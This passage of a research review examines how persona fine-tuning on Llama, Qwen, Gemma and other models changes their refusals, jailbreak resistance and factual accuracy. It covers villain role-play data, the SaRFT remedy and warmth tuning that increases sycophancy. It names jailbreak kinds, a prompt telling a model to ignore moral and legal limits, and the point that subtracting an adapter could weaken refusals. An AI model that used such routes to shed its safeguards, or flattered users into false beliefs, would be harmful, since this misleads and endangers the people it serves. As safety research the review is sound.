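A smaller experiment supports the pipeline explanation. Baines and colleagues searched Llama's behaviour in 2,500 simulated conversations for traits the Big Five might miss, and found four, including initiative and epistemic caution. They then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it. Both reduced epistemic caution. If the change in initiative had caused this, one of the adapters should have raised caution instead.

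The weights also contain a trace of a shared component. In the analysis of the ten Big Five adapters, the last and smallest direction cleanly separated the untouched instruct model from all ten. The team shifted the adapters along this direction, hoping for purer traits, but the traits disappeared. Perin and colleagues also had mixed results when they cancelled what opposite deltas have in common. The shared part may help express a trait, for instance by teaching the model to speak as a character at all.

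A control matters even more for refusals than for apologies. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on a few harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. If a personality adapter weakens refusals, the entire effect might therefore come from the fine-tuning rather than the personality.

### Agreeableness and the refusal of harmful requests

Agreeableness had the clearest effect on refusals. On CoCoNot, Llama complied more often when Baines and colleagues lowered its agreeableness. On WildJailbreak, it complied with fewer harmful requests when they raised its agreeableness, but also refused more harmless ones.

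A shared pipeline effect would not easily explain both results, since it should push compliance in the same direction whether the adapter raises or lowers agreeableness. The argument would be stronger if both results came from the same benchmark. The team describes CoCoNot as a measure of compliance with harmful requests, but it also includes many other kinds of request, so some of the extra compliance may have come from a disagreeable model confidently answering questions that have no answer. Compliance rates for each CoCoNot category would show how much.

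The direction is a little surprising, because agreeable people tend to say yes. But the constitution's definition of agreeableness includes altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance. Someone who cares about other people has a reason to refuse to help hurt them, and in these adapters that concern apparently affects refusals more than the tendency to please does.

Other training data can reverse the result. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on low-agreeableness dialogues made four models safer or left them no less safe, both against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training) and on a second set of adversarial requests. Successful jailbreaks fell especially sharply on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that became more compliant in Baines and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning on ordinary empathetic dialogues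 made three of the four models easier to jailbreak.

The two findings may concern different sides of agreeableness. Models trained on the low-agreeableness dialogues stayed as warm as before or became warmer, so they may have learned to disagree kindly, whereas lowering agreeableness by the full Big Five definition also removes altruism. This explanation is a guess, and the main experiment with those dialogues could not separate the influence of the user's turns from that of the assistant's. Training separate adapters for compliance and altruism would test it. Until then, the label "low agreeableness" is too vague to predict whether a delta will weaken or strengthen refusals.

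### Buying fewer jailbreaks with less over-refusal

No single adapter lowered harmful compliance on WildJailbreak while keeping over-refusal low. When few requests are harmful, a small rise in over-refusal can affect far more conversations than a large fall in harmful compliance. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and an adapter cuts compliance with them from 30% to 20% while raising over-refusal from 2% to 5%. It would prevent 10 harmful replies and refuse 2,997 more harmless requests. This example overstates the problem in one respect, because WildJailbreak's harmless requests are designed to resemble harmful ones and most real requests don't.

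The team got a better balance by adding together the adapters for higher agreeableness and higher conscientiousness. The pair reduced harmful compliance with only a minimal rise in over-refusal. Higher conscientiousness alone had only a small effect on the jailbreak rate and a negligible one on over-refusal.

It is unclear what the conscientiousness adapter contributed. The two adapters may interact, but the team also scaled them in the combination, and changing the scale of the agreeableness adapter could improve the balance on its own. Testing the agreeableness adapter alone, at the scale used in the combination, would settle this.

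The combination may also look good partly by chance, because there were ten adapters and a range of scales to choose from. Baines and colleagues focused on these two traits after seeing how the individual adapters performed on WildJailbreak, then tested the combination on a larger set from the same benchmark. The result would be more convincing if the same pair, at the same scales, also did well on a benchmark that wasn't used to choose it.

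If adding the higher-agreeableness adapter strengthens a model's refusals, subtracting it probably weakens them, without further training. The team acknowledges that its adapters could help with jailbreaks but considers the added danger small, because anyone who can download these models can already fine-tune them to misbehave.

### Smaller adapters and less finished models

Baines and colleagues shrank their adapters step by step and found that both the trait shift and benchmark performance remained strong even at rank 1. A rank-1 adapter stores one sixty-fourth as many numbers as a rank-64 adapter.

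A standard way to make such a cut is to write each matrix of the delta as a sum of 64 simple patterns, ordered by size:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each u is a column of numbers, each vᵀ is a row, and each σ (unrelated to the function in the DPO formula) gives the size of its pattern. Rank 1 keeps only σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. If one pattern per matrix is enough to carry a trait, the other 63 either do almost nothing or have other effects, which could include unwanted changes in refusals. Measuring refusals at both rank 64 and rank 1 would show whether they do. The team leaves open whether the reduction itself has harmful effects and whether one could train at rank 1 from the start.

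The adapters also worked on models that were only partly instruct models. The team averaged the weights of Llama's raw pre-trained version with those of its instruct version:

θ = θ_base + λ(θ_instruct − θ_base)

The trait shift held up at λ = 0.25, where the model has only a quarter of the weight change from post-training. It faded below that, though this could be because a model with so little post-training handles multiple-choice questionnaires badly. A trait delta therefore doesn't seem to need a fully post-trained model. This is convenient for reusing adapters but slightly worrying for safety, because the model that receives the adapter may have far weaker refusals than the one it came from.

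Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on multiple-choice questions. A persona that makes a model wordy may stop it from answering with a single letter, which would distort both its MMLU and personality scores. A very neurotic model might consider neuroticism a flaw and deny it on the questionnaire. They also note that they did not test whether a trait adapter still applies cleanly to a model already fine-tuned into a very different character, which matters for anyone who wants to stack personas.

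## Ninety-five fictional roles: how much refusal is lost

Many personas are particular characters, such as a film villain, a queen or a famous physicist, rather than abstract traits. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on 95 characters and tested each model on AdvBench. The original model refused 98.46% of the harmful requests, while the 95 character models refused 74.78% on average. The share of requests not refused therefore rose from about 1 in 65 to about 1 in 4.

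Because the study uses ordinary persona fine-tuning, every result is for a delta at a scale of 1. It includes no reasoning or knowledge benchmark, so its evidence is almost entirely about loss of refusal.

### From a script to training data

The characters come from RoleBench, a dataset that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) built from film and television scripts for *RoleLLM*. GPT-4 wrote a description and some catchphrases for each character, and the team checked them. Most of the data consists of everyday instructions with in-character answers. The team sampled 1,500 English instructions from existing datasets, and GPT-4 answered them as each character, using five exchanges from the script as a guide to how the character talks. In one example, Hannibal Lecter correctly counts a list of three fruits and compliments the selection.

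The smaller part concerns the character's own life. GPT-3.5 wrote question-answer pairs from pieces of the script and gave each pair a confidence rating. The team kept the highest-rated pairs and removed near-duplicates. On average, each of the 95 English-speaking characters has about 1,500 general samples and 200 about itself.

Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data. Two of their rules were that a character should conceal that it is an AI and should not reject the instruction. Tuning on RoleBench therefore exposes a model to well over a thousand replies in which the character, whether a murderer or a saint, apparently never admits to being an AI or refuses an instruction.

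### What counted as a refusal

GPT-4o received each request with the model's answer and labeled the answer "yes" if it explicitly rejected the question and "no" if it did not. It did not assess whether answers labeled "no" contained anything harmful.

The paper's examples show the difference. One BeaverTails question asks what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink. The original Llama's response warns that it could kill her, which is a good answer but not quite a rejection. After ordinary tuning on Gaston, the vain hunter from Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, the model's response laughs at the idea. That response is callous and omits a warning the user may need, but it gives no help with a poisoning. When a user asks the model tuned on Stephen Hawking about making ammunition, the response mentions which materials are suitable, which partly answers the question but falls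 well short of instructions.

The drop in refusal rate from 98% to 75% probably overstates the rise in usable harmful help, because some of the lost refusals became jokes or evasions. This is less of a problem with AdvBench than with BeaverTails, since a warning is rarely a complete answer to a direct command.

### Ten characters on three models

Zhao and colleagues chose ten of the characters for a closer comparison. They trained Llama and two other instruct models on each character, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The table gives refusal rates as percentages, averaged over the ten characters.

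| | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 98.46 | 91.40 | 95.33 | 95.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.40 | 69.31 | 73.20 | 72.97 |
| LoRA | 87.75 | 78.77 | 83.43 | 83.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 99.04 | 91.90 | 92.00 | 94.31 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.19 | 77.14 | 78.60 | 81.31 |
| LoRA | 89.90 | 79.32 | 79.67 | 82.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 99.42 | 95.20 | 99.67 | 98.10 |
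| Full fine-tuning | 93.12 | 89.08 | 92.13 | 91.44 |
| LoRA | 85.04 | 85.79 | 86.27 | 85.69 |

Refusals fell in all 18 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also gave the untuned Llama a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described a role and told it to ignore moral and legal constraints. With that prompt, it refused 63.30% of the BeaverTails requests. Full fine-tuning on a character, without any such instruction, lowered the rate nearly as much, to 69.31%.

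Under full fine-tuning, Llama loses an average of 22 points, compared with 13 for Qwen and under 7 for Gemma. With LoRA, all three lose between 11 and 13 points, so how the models rank depends on the fine-tuning method.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that LoRA helps preserve safety because it changes fewer weights. Their adapters had a rank of 32 and altered only two of the matrices in each attention layer. But Gemma lost almost twice as much refusal with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, so changing fewer weights doesn't always preserve more refusal. The LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which makes it hard to say how much of any difference comes from the adapter itself.

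A stronger character doesn't explain the pattern either. RoleBench scores a reply by Rouge-L, which measures how closely its word sequence matches a reference answer. Llama's average rose from 21.50 to 26.62 with full fine-tuning and to 27.62 with LoRA, so the LoRA version gained slightly more on role-play while losing about half as much refusal. Part of both gains may come from shorter replies, because RoleBench replies average about 30 words and a long reply from an instruct model matches a short reference badly even when it is correct.

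### Jailbreak prompts

The team also disguised AdvBench requests with five kinds of jailbreak. Judging by the averages, tuning seems to have lowered Llama's refusal rate but slightly raised those of the other two models. The table shows refusal rates before and after full fine-tuning. The paper gives Gemma's mean after tuning as 35.94, but the five scores average 33.9, so the table uses 33.9.

| Kind of jailbreak | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
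|---|---|---|---|
| An unscrupulous persona for the model to adopt | 100 → 53.2 | 92 → 68.2 | 6 → 7.5 |
| Wording found by automatic search | 100 → 29.9 | 47 → 65.7 | 31 → 12.2 |
| A computed string added to the request | 90 → 56.6 | 88 → 75.8 | 90 → 71.8 |
| A request in cipher | 75 → 48.8 | 0 → 20.0 | 25 → 77.5 |
| A request hidden in code | 29 → 42.0 | 1 → 7.0 | 0 → 0.7 |
| Mean | 78.8 → 46.1 | 45.6 → 47.3 | 30.4 → 33.9 |

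The two small improvements depend on the cipher. Without that row, Qwen's mean falls from 57.0% to 54.2% and Gemma's from 31.8% to 23.1%.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that tuning made the models worse at reading encoded text and code, so the disguised requests no longer worked. If so, the apparent safety gain is really a loss of capability. This explanation isn't fully convincing, because a model that couldn't decode a request would be more likely to produce nonsense than an explicit rejection. Asking the tuned models harmless questions in the same ciphers would show whether they could still read them.

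The cipher scores may also rest on very little data. The paper describes 100 requests for this test, but every cipher score for Qwen and Gemma, under all the methods compared, is a multiple of 2.5. Averages over ten characters would follow that pattern if each character's score came from only four items, but the pattern would be very unlikely with 100 items.

With LoRA, Llama's mean under jailbreaks fell only to 73.3%. Qwen's rose to 52.3%, and Gemma's fell to 26.0%.

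### Villains lose the most

Zhao and colleagues write that the more villainous a character is, the more its safety deteriorates. They sorted the characters by hand into mostly positive, mostly negative and hard to classify, rather than rating villainy on a scale, then randomly drew four from the first group, four from the second and two from the third. The positive characters drawn were D'Artagnan, Stephen Hawking, Queen Catherine and Caesar, the ape leader from *Planet of the Apes*. The negative ones were Freddy Krueger, Gaston, Deadpool and Dr Frank-N-Furter. The two hard-to-classify characters were Stifler from *American Pie* and Jack, a five-year-old captive. The team acknowledges that such judgements are subjective. Frank-N-Furter's entry, for instance, is mostly about flamboyance and rebellion.

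The analysis gives refusal rates after ordinary tuning for four of the characters, along with the share of each character's training data that the paper's remedy, described below, marks as risky.

| | Group | Refusal rate | Training data marked as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger | Negative | 23.50% | 40.38% |
| Gaston | Negative | 44.70% | 41.27% |
| Stephen Hawking | Positive | 88.90% | 19.67% |
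| Queen Catherine | Positive | 94.00% | 27.23% |

If these rates come from the fully tuned Llama models, Freddy and Gaston account for more than half of the average loss across all ten characters, whichever of the three tests the rates refer to. The other eight would then have an average refusal rate of 78% to 87%, depending on the test, a loss of 11 to 13 points.

The evidence for a graded relationship is weaker. The paper describes a clear correlation between a character's traits and its safety risks but gives no coefficient, and its groups are too coarse to show whether a mild villain loses less refusal than a monstrous one. The share of risky data separates the two groups but doesn't track refusal within them. Freddy refuses far less often than Gaston although slightly less of its data is risky, and Hawking refuses less often than Queen Catherine although much less of its data is risky.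 With 95 models already trained, the team could have run a much stronger test by asking several people to rate every character and comparing the ratings with the refusal rates.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, tested the link by changing the training mix instead. They labelled 21 of RoleBench's 95 characters as villains and trained Llama-3-8B on mixes with 0% to 50% villain dialogues. As the share rose, the model's scores for recognising offensive and biased content fell steadily, while its role-play scores improved. This comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the share of villain dialogues changes while the method stays the same.

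This is only indirect evidence about refusals, though, because the safety test, SafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions. A model can know that a statement is offensive and still help with a harmful request. The definition of a villain is also partly circular, because Tang and colleagues chose the 21 characters for their potential to produce biased or harmful content.

Their idea of risk coupling may help explain Freddy's score. They argue that a villain becomes dangerous mainly when the request fits the character's story, such as asking the Joker about bombs. Many harmful requests involve violence, which suits a killer like Freddy better than a pompous hunter. The result also fits the finding in *Persona Cartography* that lower agreeableness made Llama more compliant, since villains are extremely disagreeable.

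### Why harmless characters lose refusals too

Po, named in the paper's title, is the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. In an opening illustration, the model uses his playful tone to justify a harmful act, but he isn't one of the ten characters, and the paper gives no refusal rate for him. The measured cases are less dramatic. The original Llama refuses 91% to 98% of requests, depending on the test, so the Hawking role lowered the refusal rate by somewhere between 2 and 10 percentage points, and the Queen Catherine role may have barely lowered it.

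Refusal still falls by an average of 11 to 13 points outside the two worst villains, which the villains' personalities can't explain. The training data might be the cause, since RoleBench removes refusals and any admission of being an AI from every character's replies, and there is separate evidence that this filtering affects refusal.

That evidence comes from *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from BIG5-CHAT's. The team used LoRA to train three instruct models on harmless datasets, including about 26,000 GPT-4 answers to questions about Singapore. About 15% of those answers contain a remark such as "as a language model", often with an apology for not knowing about recent events. The team rewrote the answers as plain prose, then trained one set of models with the remarks left in and another with them removed. They asked each model 5,000 harmful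 questions and used a judge model to count the unsafe answers.

Removing the remarks raised Llama-3's share of unsafe answers from 3.06% to 39.32%. Mistral's rose from 24.00% to 37.98%, but Qwen2's rose only from 4.34% to 5.78%. The Llama result is surprising because the data contains nothing harmful and involves no character. The remarks combine a statement of identity with a mild refusal, both of which RoleBench leaves out, and the experiment can't show which of the two protected the model.

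The form of the answers may also contribute. Li and colleagues found that rewriting answers as structured lists preserved safety better in most cases, perhaps because such lists resemble what these models already produce. RoleBench replies are short and chatty, very unlike structured lists.

None of this proves that the missing remarks caused the losses in Zhao and colleagues' models. A control adapter trained on the same instructions, with plain, characterless answers and the same two cleaning rules, could help settle the question by showing how much refusal is lost without a character.

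### Naming a role without changing the answers

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of a role on its own. Every instruction in their medical dataset opens with "Answer the question truthfully, you are a medical professional." They made a version without this line and kept the answers the same. To the Singapore dataset, they added a line that assigned the model the role of tourist guide. The table shows how the percentage of unsafe answers changes when the role line is present, first for plain harmful questions and then for 5,000 jailbreak versions. Positive numbers mean the model was less safe with the role line.

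| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, original answers | +1.3, +6.8 | +3.9, −2.0 | +0.6, −1.9 |
| Singapore, plain prose | +1.4, +3.8 | +2.0, −3.7 | −0.1, −6.4 |
| Singapore, plain prose without AI remarks | +24.9, +6.0 | −5.2, +0.7 | +0.6, +6.5 |
| Medical, original answers | +1.4, +18.5 | +0.8, +0.3 | −2.3, +1.7 |
| Medical, structured lists | +1.5, +24.6 | −2.2, +0.3 | +0.4, −0.4 |

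The role line made Llama less safe in all ten comparisons, by up to 25 points. It made Mistral safer in four of ten and Qwen2 safer in five of ten.

This result can be consistent with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose Qwen and Gemma models also lost refusals, because the experiments change different things. In the medical and Singapore data, the role affects only the instruction, and the answers still read like those of a helpful assistant, whereas RoleBench changes the answers themselves. A Qwen model could easily ignore a line about being a tourist guide and still lose refusals after training on a thousand replies in Gaston's voice.

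The results also depend on how each team counts failures. Zhao and colleagues count any reply without an explicit rejection as a lost refusal, while Li and colleagues count only unsafe content. Zhao and colleagues would certainly count Gaston's laughter about the bleach as a lost refusal, but Li and colleagues might consider it safe.

A ceiling effect may explain some of the disagreement about jailbreaks. Before any tuning, jailbreaks already succeeded 94% of the time on Mistral and 87% on Qwen2, but only 37% on Llama, so a role line could not raise Mistral's rate much. It doesn't explain the results on plain questions, where Qwen2 started at only 4% and hardly changed.

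Li and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is tied to a particular role. Meta's system prompt for Llama 2 described the model as a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant", so a new role might displace the one in which it learned to refuse. They also observed that the role line left the training loss unchanged, which suggests the role examples were no harder to learn. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the team calls the mechanism mysterious. It also fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' LoRA results, in which Llama was no more fragile than Qwen or Gemma.

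Chance may account for the smaller changes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Li and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, so a rise or fall of two points for Mistral or Qwen2 is weak evidence of a real effect. Llama's larger losses are harder to attribute to chance, especially as all ten comparisons show a loss.

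The best way to reconcile the studies would be to train the same models on every combination of role line and in-character answers, then score the replies with both judges. The in-character answers would most likely matter for every model and the role line mainly for Llama, but that is a guess.

### SaRFT: holding the model still on risky replies

Zhao and colleagues propose Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT) as a remedy. It looks for the training replies most likely to weaken safety and limits how far the model can shift when trained on them.

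The search uses the instruct model under three conditions. With no system prompt, it is the reference, π_ref. With a description of the character in the prompt, it becomes π_role. Adding instructions to be disrespectful and dishonest, and to answer everything regardless of morality or law, gives π_unsafe. For each instruction x with training reply y, the method computes two scores:

s_role = log(π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

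s_unsafe = log(π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Each score is positive if its prompt makes the reply more likely than it is without one. SaRFT marks a reply as risky when s_unsafe is greater than s_role. Suppose the model gives a reply a probability of 1% with no prompt, 4% with the character prompt and 6% with the unsafe one, though real replies are far less probable. Then s_role is log 4, or about 1.4, and s_unsafe is log 6, or about 1.8, so the reply counts as risky.

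Both scores divide by the same reference probability, so it cancels when they are compared. A reply therefore counts as risky exactly when π_unsafe(y|x) is larger than π_role(y|x), meaning the unsafe instructions make it more likely than the character description alone does. Those instructions also call for rudeness, so the test will mark some replies that are merely rude. This fits what Zhao and colleagues saw when they read the selections. Gaston's risky replies were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest, while Hawking's showed little of his character.

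Training then minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_CE + λ × L_KL

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the in-character replies more probability. It covers all the training data, including the risky replies. L_KL covers only the risky ones:

L_KL = Σ p(y|x) × log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x))

Here p is the probability from the model in training and p_ref is the probability from the original. This KL divergence penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. On a risky reply, the two terms conflict, and λ sets the balance between them. Zhao and colleagues used different values of λ for different characters and models. If they chose these values by looking at the refusal tests, the results are somewhat optimistic.

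The next table compares SaRFT with other ways of protecting a Llama model during fine-tuning. Refusal is the mean of the three harmful-request tests, and role-play is the mean RoleBench score. For Vaccine with LoRA, the paper's printed means (83.36 and 20.89) don't match the individual scores, so the table gives means recalculated from those scores.

| Method | What it does | Full: refusal | Full: role-play | LoRA: refusal | LoRA: role-play |
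|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No tuning | 95.06 | 21.50 | 95.06 | 21.50 |
| Ordinary tuning | No protection | 72.97 | 26.62 | 83.32 | 27.62 |
| SEAL | Trains a ranker to favour safe examples | 73.83 | 26.91 | 93.76 | 24.21 |
| SafeInstr | Adds safety examples to the data | 76.72 | 27.14 | 86.64 | 27.35 |
| Vaccine | Trains the model to withstand small disturbances | 74.49 | 26.76 | 92.81 | 23.11 |
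| SPPFT | Freezes the layers most important for safety | 78.13 | 27.09 | 82.22 | 26.99 |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the adapter towards safer weights | – | – | 84.93 | 26.74 |
| SaRFT | Penalises movement on risky replies | 87.08 | 26.91 | 93.55 | 26.38 |

With full fine-tuning, SaRFT restores nearly two thirds of Llama's lost refusals without lowering the role-play score. The other methods restore far fewer. Under jailbreaks, Llama's refusal rate is 46.10% after ordinary tuning and 62.48% with SaRFT. SaRFT also raises mean refusal on harmful requests from 81.31% to 91.98% for Qwen and from 91.44% to 95.15% for Gemma. Their role-play scores, 26.33 and 28.69, barely differ from those after ordinary tuning.

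The advantage is smaller with LoRA. On Llama, SEAL refuses slightly more often than SaRFT but plays the character less well. SaRFT keeps about four fifths of the role-play gain, and its refusal rates of 92.93% for Qwen and 96.98% for Gemma are within about 1.5 points of the original models' rates.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the KL penalty to a random selection of replies, the same size as SaRFT's, in the full fine-tuning of Llama. This raised refusal of plain harmful requests from 72.97% to 82.86%, and SaRFT's selection added about 4 points more. The penalty therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain on these requests even when the replies are chosen at random. Selection matters more for jailbreaks, where the random version was hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

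A developer who already has a persona delta would have to retrain to use SaRFT. ROSE, which the paper also tests, works during text generation instead. At each step, it compares the next-token probabilities under a normal prompt and under one that calls for unsafe output, then lowers the scores of tokens that the unsafe prompt makes more likely. On the fully tuned Llama, ROSE raised refusal to 94.48%, almost the original rate, but cut the role-play score from 26.62 to 23.67, losing more than half of the gain from tuning. In principle, it could be used with a delta at any scale.

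Zhao and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the recovered refusals could have come with over-refusal. A model that refused often would lose points on RoleBench, but most RoleBench questions are too ordinary for a cautious model to refuse.

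## A warmer manner: factual errors that standard benchmarks miss

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five instruct models to sound warmer, a trait that seems much safer to add to a chat model than villainy. The warm models gave more wrong answers to factual and medical questions, but their scores on MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench mostly held. A revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, later appeared in *Nature* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Both versions study ordinary persona fine-tuning, so they are evidence about a delta at a scale of 1.

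### Making five models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The team drew 1,617 conversations in equal shares from six types: refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 replies in the voice of a close friend, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The team checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

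They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Mistral-Small, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. They measured warmth with SocioT Warmth, which uses the small model GPT-2 to estimate how probable a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Human raters also judged the tuned models' replies warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second pass.

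The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions), and 125 from Disinfo, which covers conspiracy theories and other false claims. The models answered in free text. GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer, so a warm reply that offered some reassurance before giving the right answer still counted.

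### One question in four wordings

One Disinfo question is whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina. In the plain wording, the user asks only that. In the sad wording, the user says something like "I'm feeling down about everything lately" and mentions talking to friends about the subject before asking. In the false-belief wording, the user claims to have told those friends that Hitler escaped. The fourth wording includes both the sad remark and the false belief. The right answer is the same in all four, since the user's mood and beliefs aren't evidence about what happened to Hitler.

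The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) quotes two replies to a version of the prompt that includes the false belief that Hitler escaped. The original model said he did not escape and gave the date of his suicide. The warm model suggested that they "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and cited declassified documents in support of the escape.

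The effect of each wording is clearest when averaged over many questions. This table gives the percentage of Qwen's answers that were correct across all four question sets.

| Wording | Original Qwen | Warm Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 82.7 | 73.0 |
| Sad remark | 81.6 | 60.8 |
| False belief | 78.9 | 65.7 |
| Sad remark and false belief | 76.8 | 49.3 |

The sad remark alone lowered the original model's accuracy by about 1 point and the warm model's by 12.

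### More errors at similar benchmark scores

Across the five models, error rates rose by 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Ibrahim and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of warmth while allowing for differences between models and question sets:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.427w

Here p is the probability of a wrong answer, w is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one, and a depends on the model and question set. Warmth therefore multiplies the odds of an error by e^0.427, or about 1.53. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, which this would raise to about 6% and 45%. The average rise is 7.4 points. The abstract's "+10 to +30 percentage points" applies to the worse conditions, since on plain questions only Mistral's error rate rose by more than 10 points.

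The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

The next table shows these losses alongside the benchmark scores. The benchmark columns show percentages before and after tuning. The AdvBench percentages are refusal rates. The last four columns show the change in conversational accuracy, in points.

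| | MMLU | GSM8K | AdvBench | Plain | Sad | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 63.8 → 55.2 | 77.1 → 75.2 | 97.9 → 98.3 | −0.3 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 70.5 → 70.5 | 84.9 → 82.2 | 51.5 → 52.1 | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 81.7 → 82.9 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 99.0 → 98.7 | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 83.4 → 83.3 | 89.3 → 88.9 | 95.4 → 93.5 | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
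| GPT-4o | 84.3 → 82.2 | 85.9 → 86.7 | 98.7 → 98.5 | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

The models' MMLU losses don't rank them by how much they lost on plain questions. Mistral lost the most on plain questions with no change in its MMLU score, while Llama-8B had the largest MMLU loss and almost no loss on plain questions. Some of Llama-8B's MMLU loss may come from changes in answer format, because the team used pattern matching to find the answers. GPT-4o's 2-point MMLU loss also looks real, since the 95% confidence intervals before and after tuning don't overlap, although the paper treats Llama-8B as the only exception to stable benchmark scores.

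The averages don't show how much the models differed. Sadness widened the gap for Qwen and both Llamas but narrowed it for Mistral and GPT-4o. Sycophancy also explains only part of the 11-point gap with false beliefs, because warm models make more mistakes even when the user states no belief. In the regression for sycophancy, the gap without a stated belief is 7.6 points, which leaves about 3.4 for the belief itself. On questions with no emotional or other personal remark, adding a false belief hurt the warm versions of Mistral and Llama-70B no more than it hurt the originals.

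### Why the benchmarks miss the errors

The warm models seem to have kept most of the relevant knowledge. Warm Qwen's accuracy dropped by 12 points when the user added a remark about a bad week, which would hardly matter if the model had forgotten the facts. The tuning apparently changed when the model gives the correct answer more than whether it knows it. MMLU can miss this change because its questions don't come from a user with feelings about the answer, and a one-letter answer leaves no room to soften a correction or call a falsehood an open debate. GSM8K requires more writing, but users rarely have feelings about the answer to an arithmetic problem.

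The sampling settings may also contribute. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable option, and the team used 0.2 for MMLU and GSM8K but 0.8 for the conversational questions. Suppose an answer depends on a single choice between a true and a false statement, and the model gives the true one a probability of p at temperature 1. At temperature T, it picks the true one with probability

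p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If tuning lowers p from 80% to 70%, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98.6% at a temperature of 0.2, and from 85% to 74% at 0.8. A test at 0.2 would therefore barely detect a change that is obvious at 0.8. Rerunning the conversational questions at 0.2 would show how much of the gap comes from temperature.

The AdvBench scores probably stayed stable for a different reason, which is that the warmth study kept refusals in its training data to avoid training them away. RoleBench left refusals out, and the characters trained on it lost many of theirs. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the contrast, but the comparison suggests that training for warmth weakens refusals less than training on data without any refusals.

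AdvBench also misses a change in how the models handle medical questions. The team searched all replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI" as signs of refusal. Of 14,000 replies to MedQA questions, the number containing such phrases fell after warmth tuning from 633 to 50 for Llama-70B and from 708 to 56 for Llama-8B. After cold tuning, described below, Llama-70B's count was 710. The warm models may have used different wording to decline, or they may have become more willing to offer a diagnosis.

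This affects the error rates slightly, because the team left these replies out of the MedQA scores. If the warm Llamas answered questions that the originals declined, and got every one wrong, their MedQA error rates could rise by 4 or 5 points for that reason alone. The exclusions can't explain the main result, because Qwen had large accuracy losses even though its number of excluded MedQA replies only went from 32 to 64.

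### Cold tuning and warm prompts

Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether shorter replies caused the errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and original ones 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

They then tuned Qwen, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning concise, direct and emotionally neutral. For the two open models, they also kept the training settings the same. In a separate test, they asked for warmth in the system prompt without changing the weights. The table shows how many points accuracy changed from the original model, for the two models with results in the preprint.

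| | Plain | Sad | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, cold tuning | +7.1 | +4.4 | +5.9 | +4.2 |
| Llama-70B, warm prompt | +4.4 | +2.1 | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-32B, cold tuning | −1.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen-32B, warm prompt | −4.1 | −5.1 | −9.3 | −10.3 |

The cold results show that tuning on these conversations does not always lower accuracy. They also make it unlikely that GPT-4o introduced factual mistakes while rewriting the replies. According to the preprint, the cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most such mistakes would have carried over.

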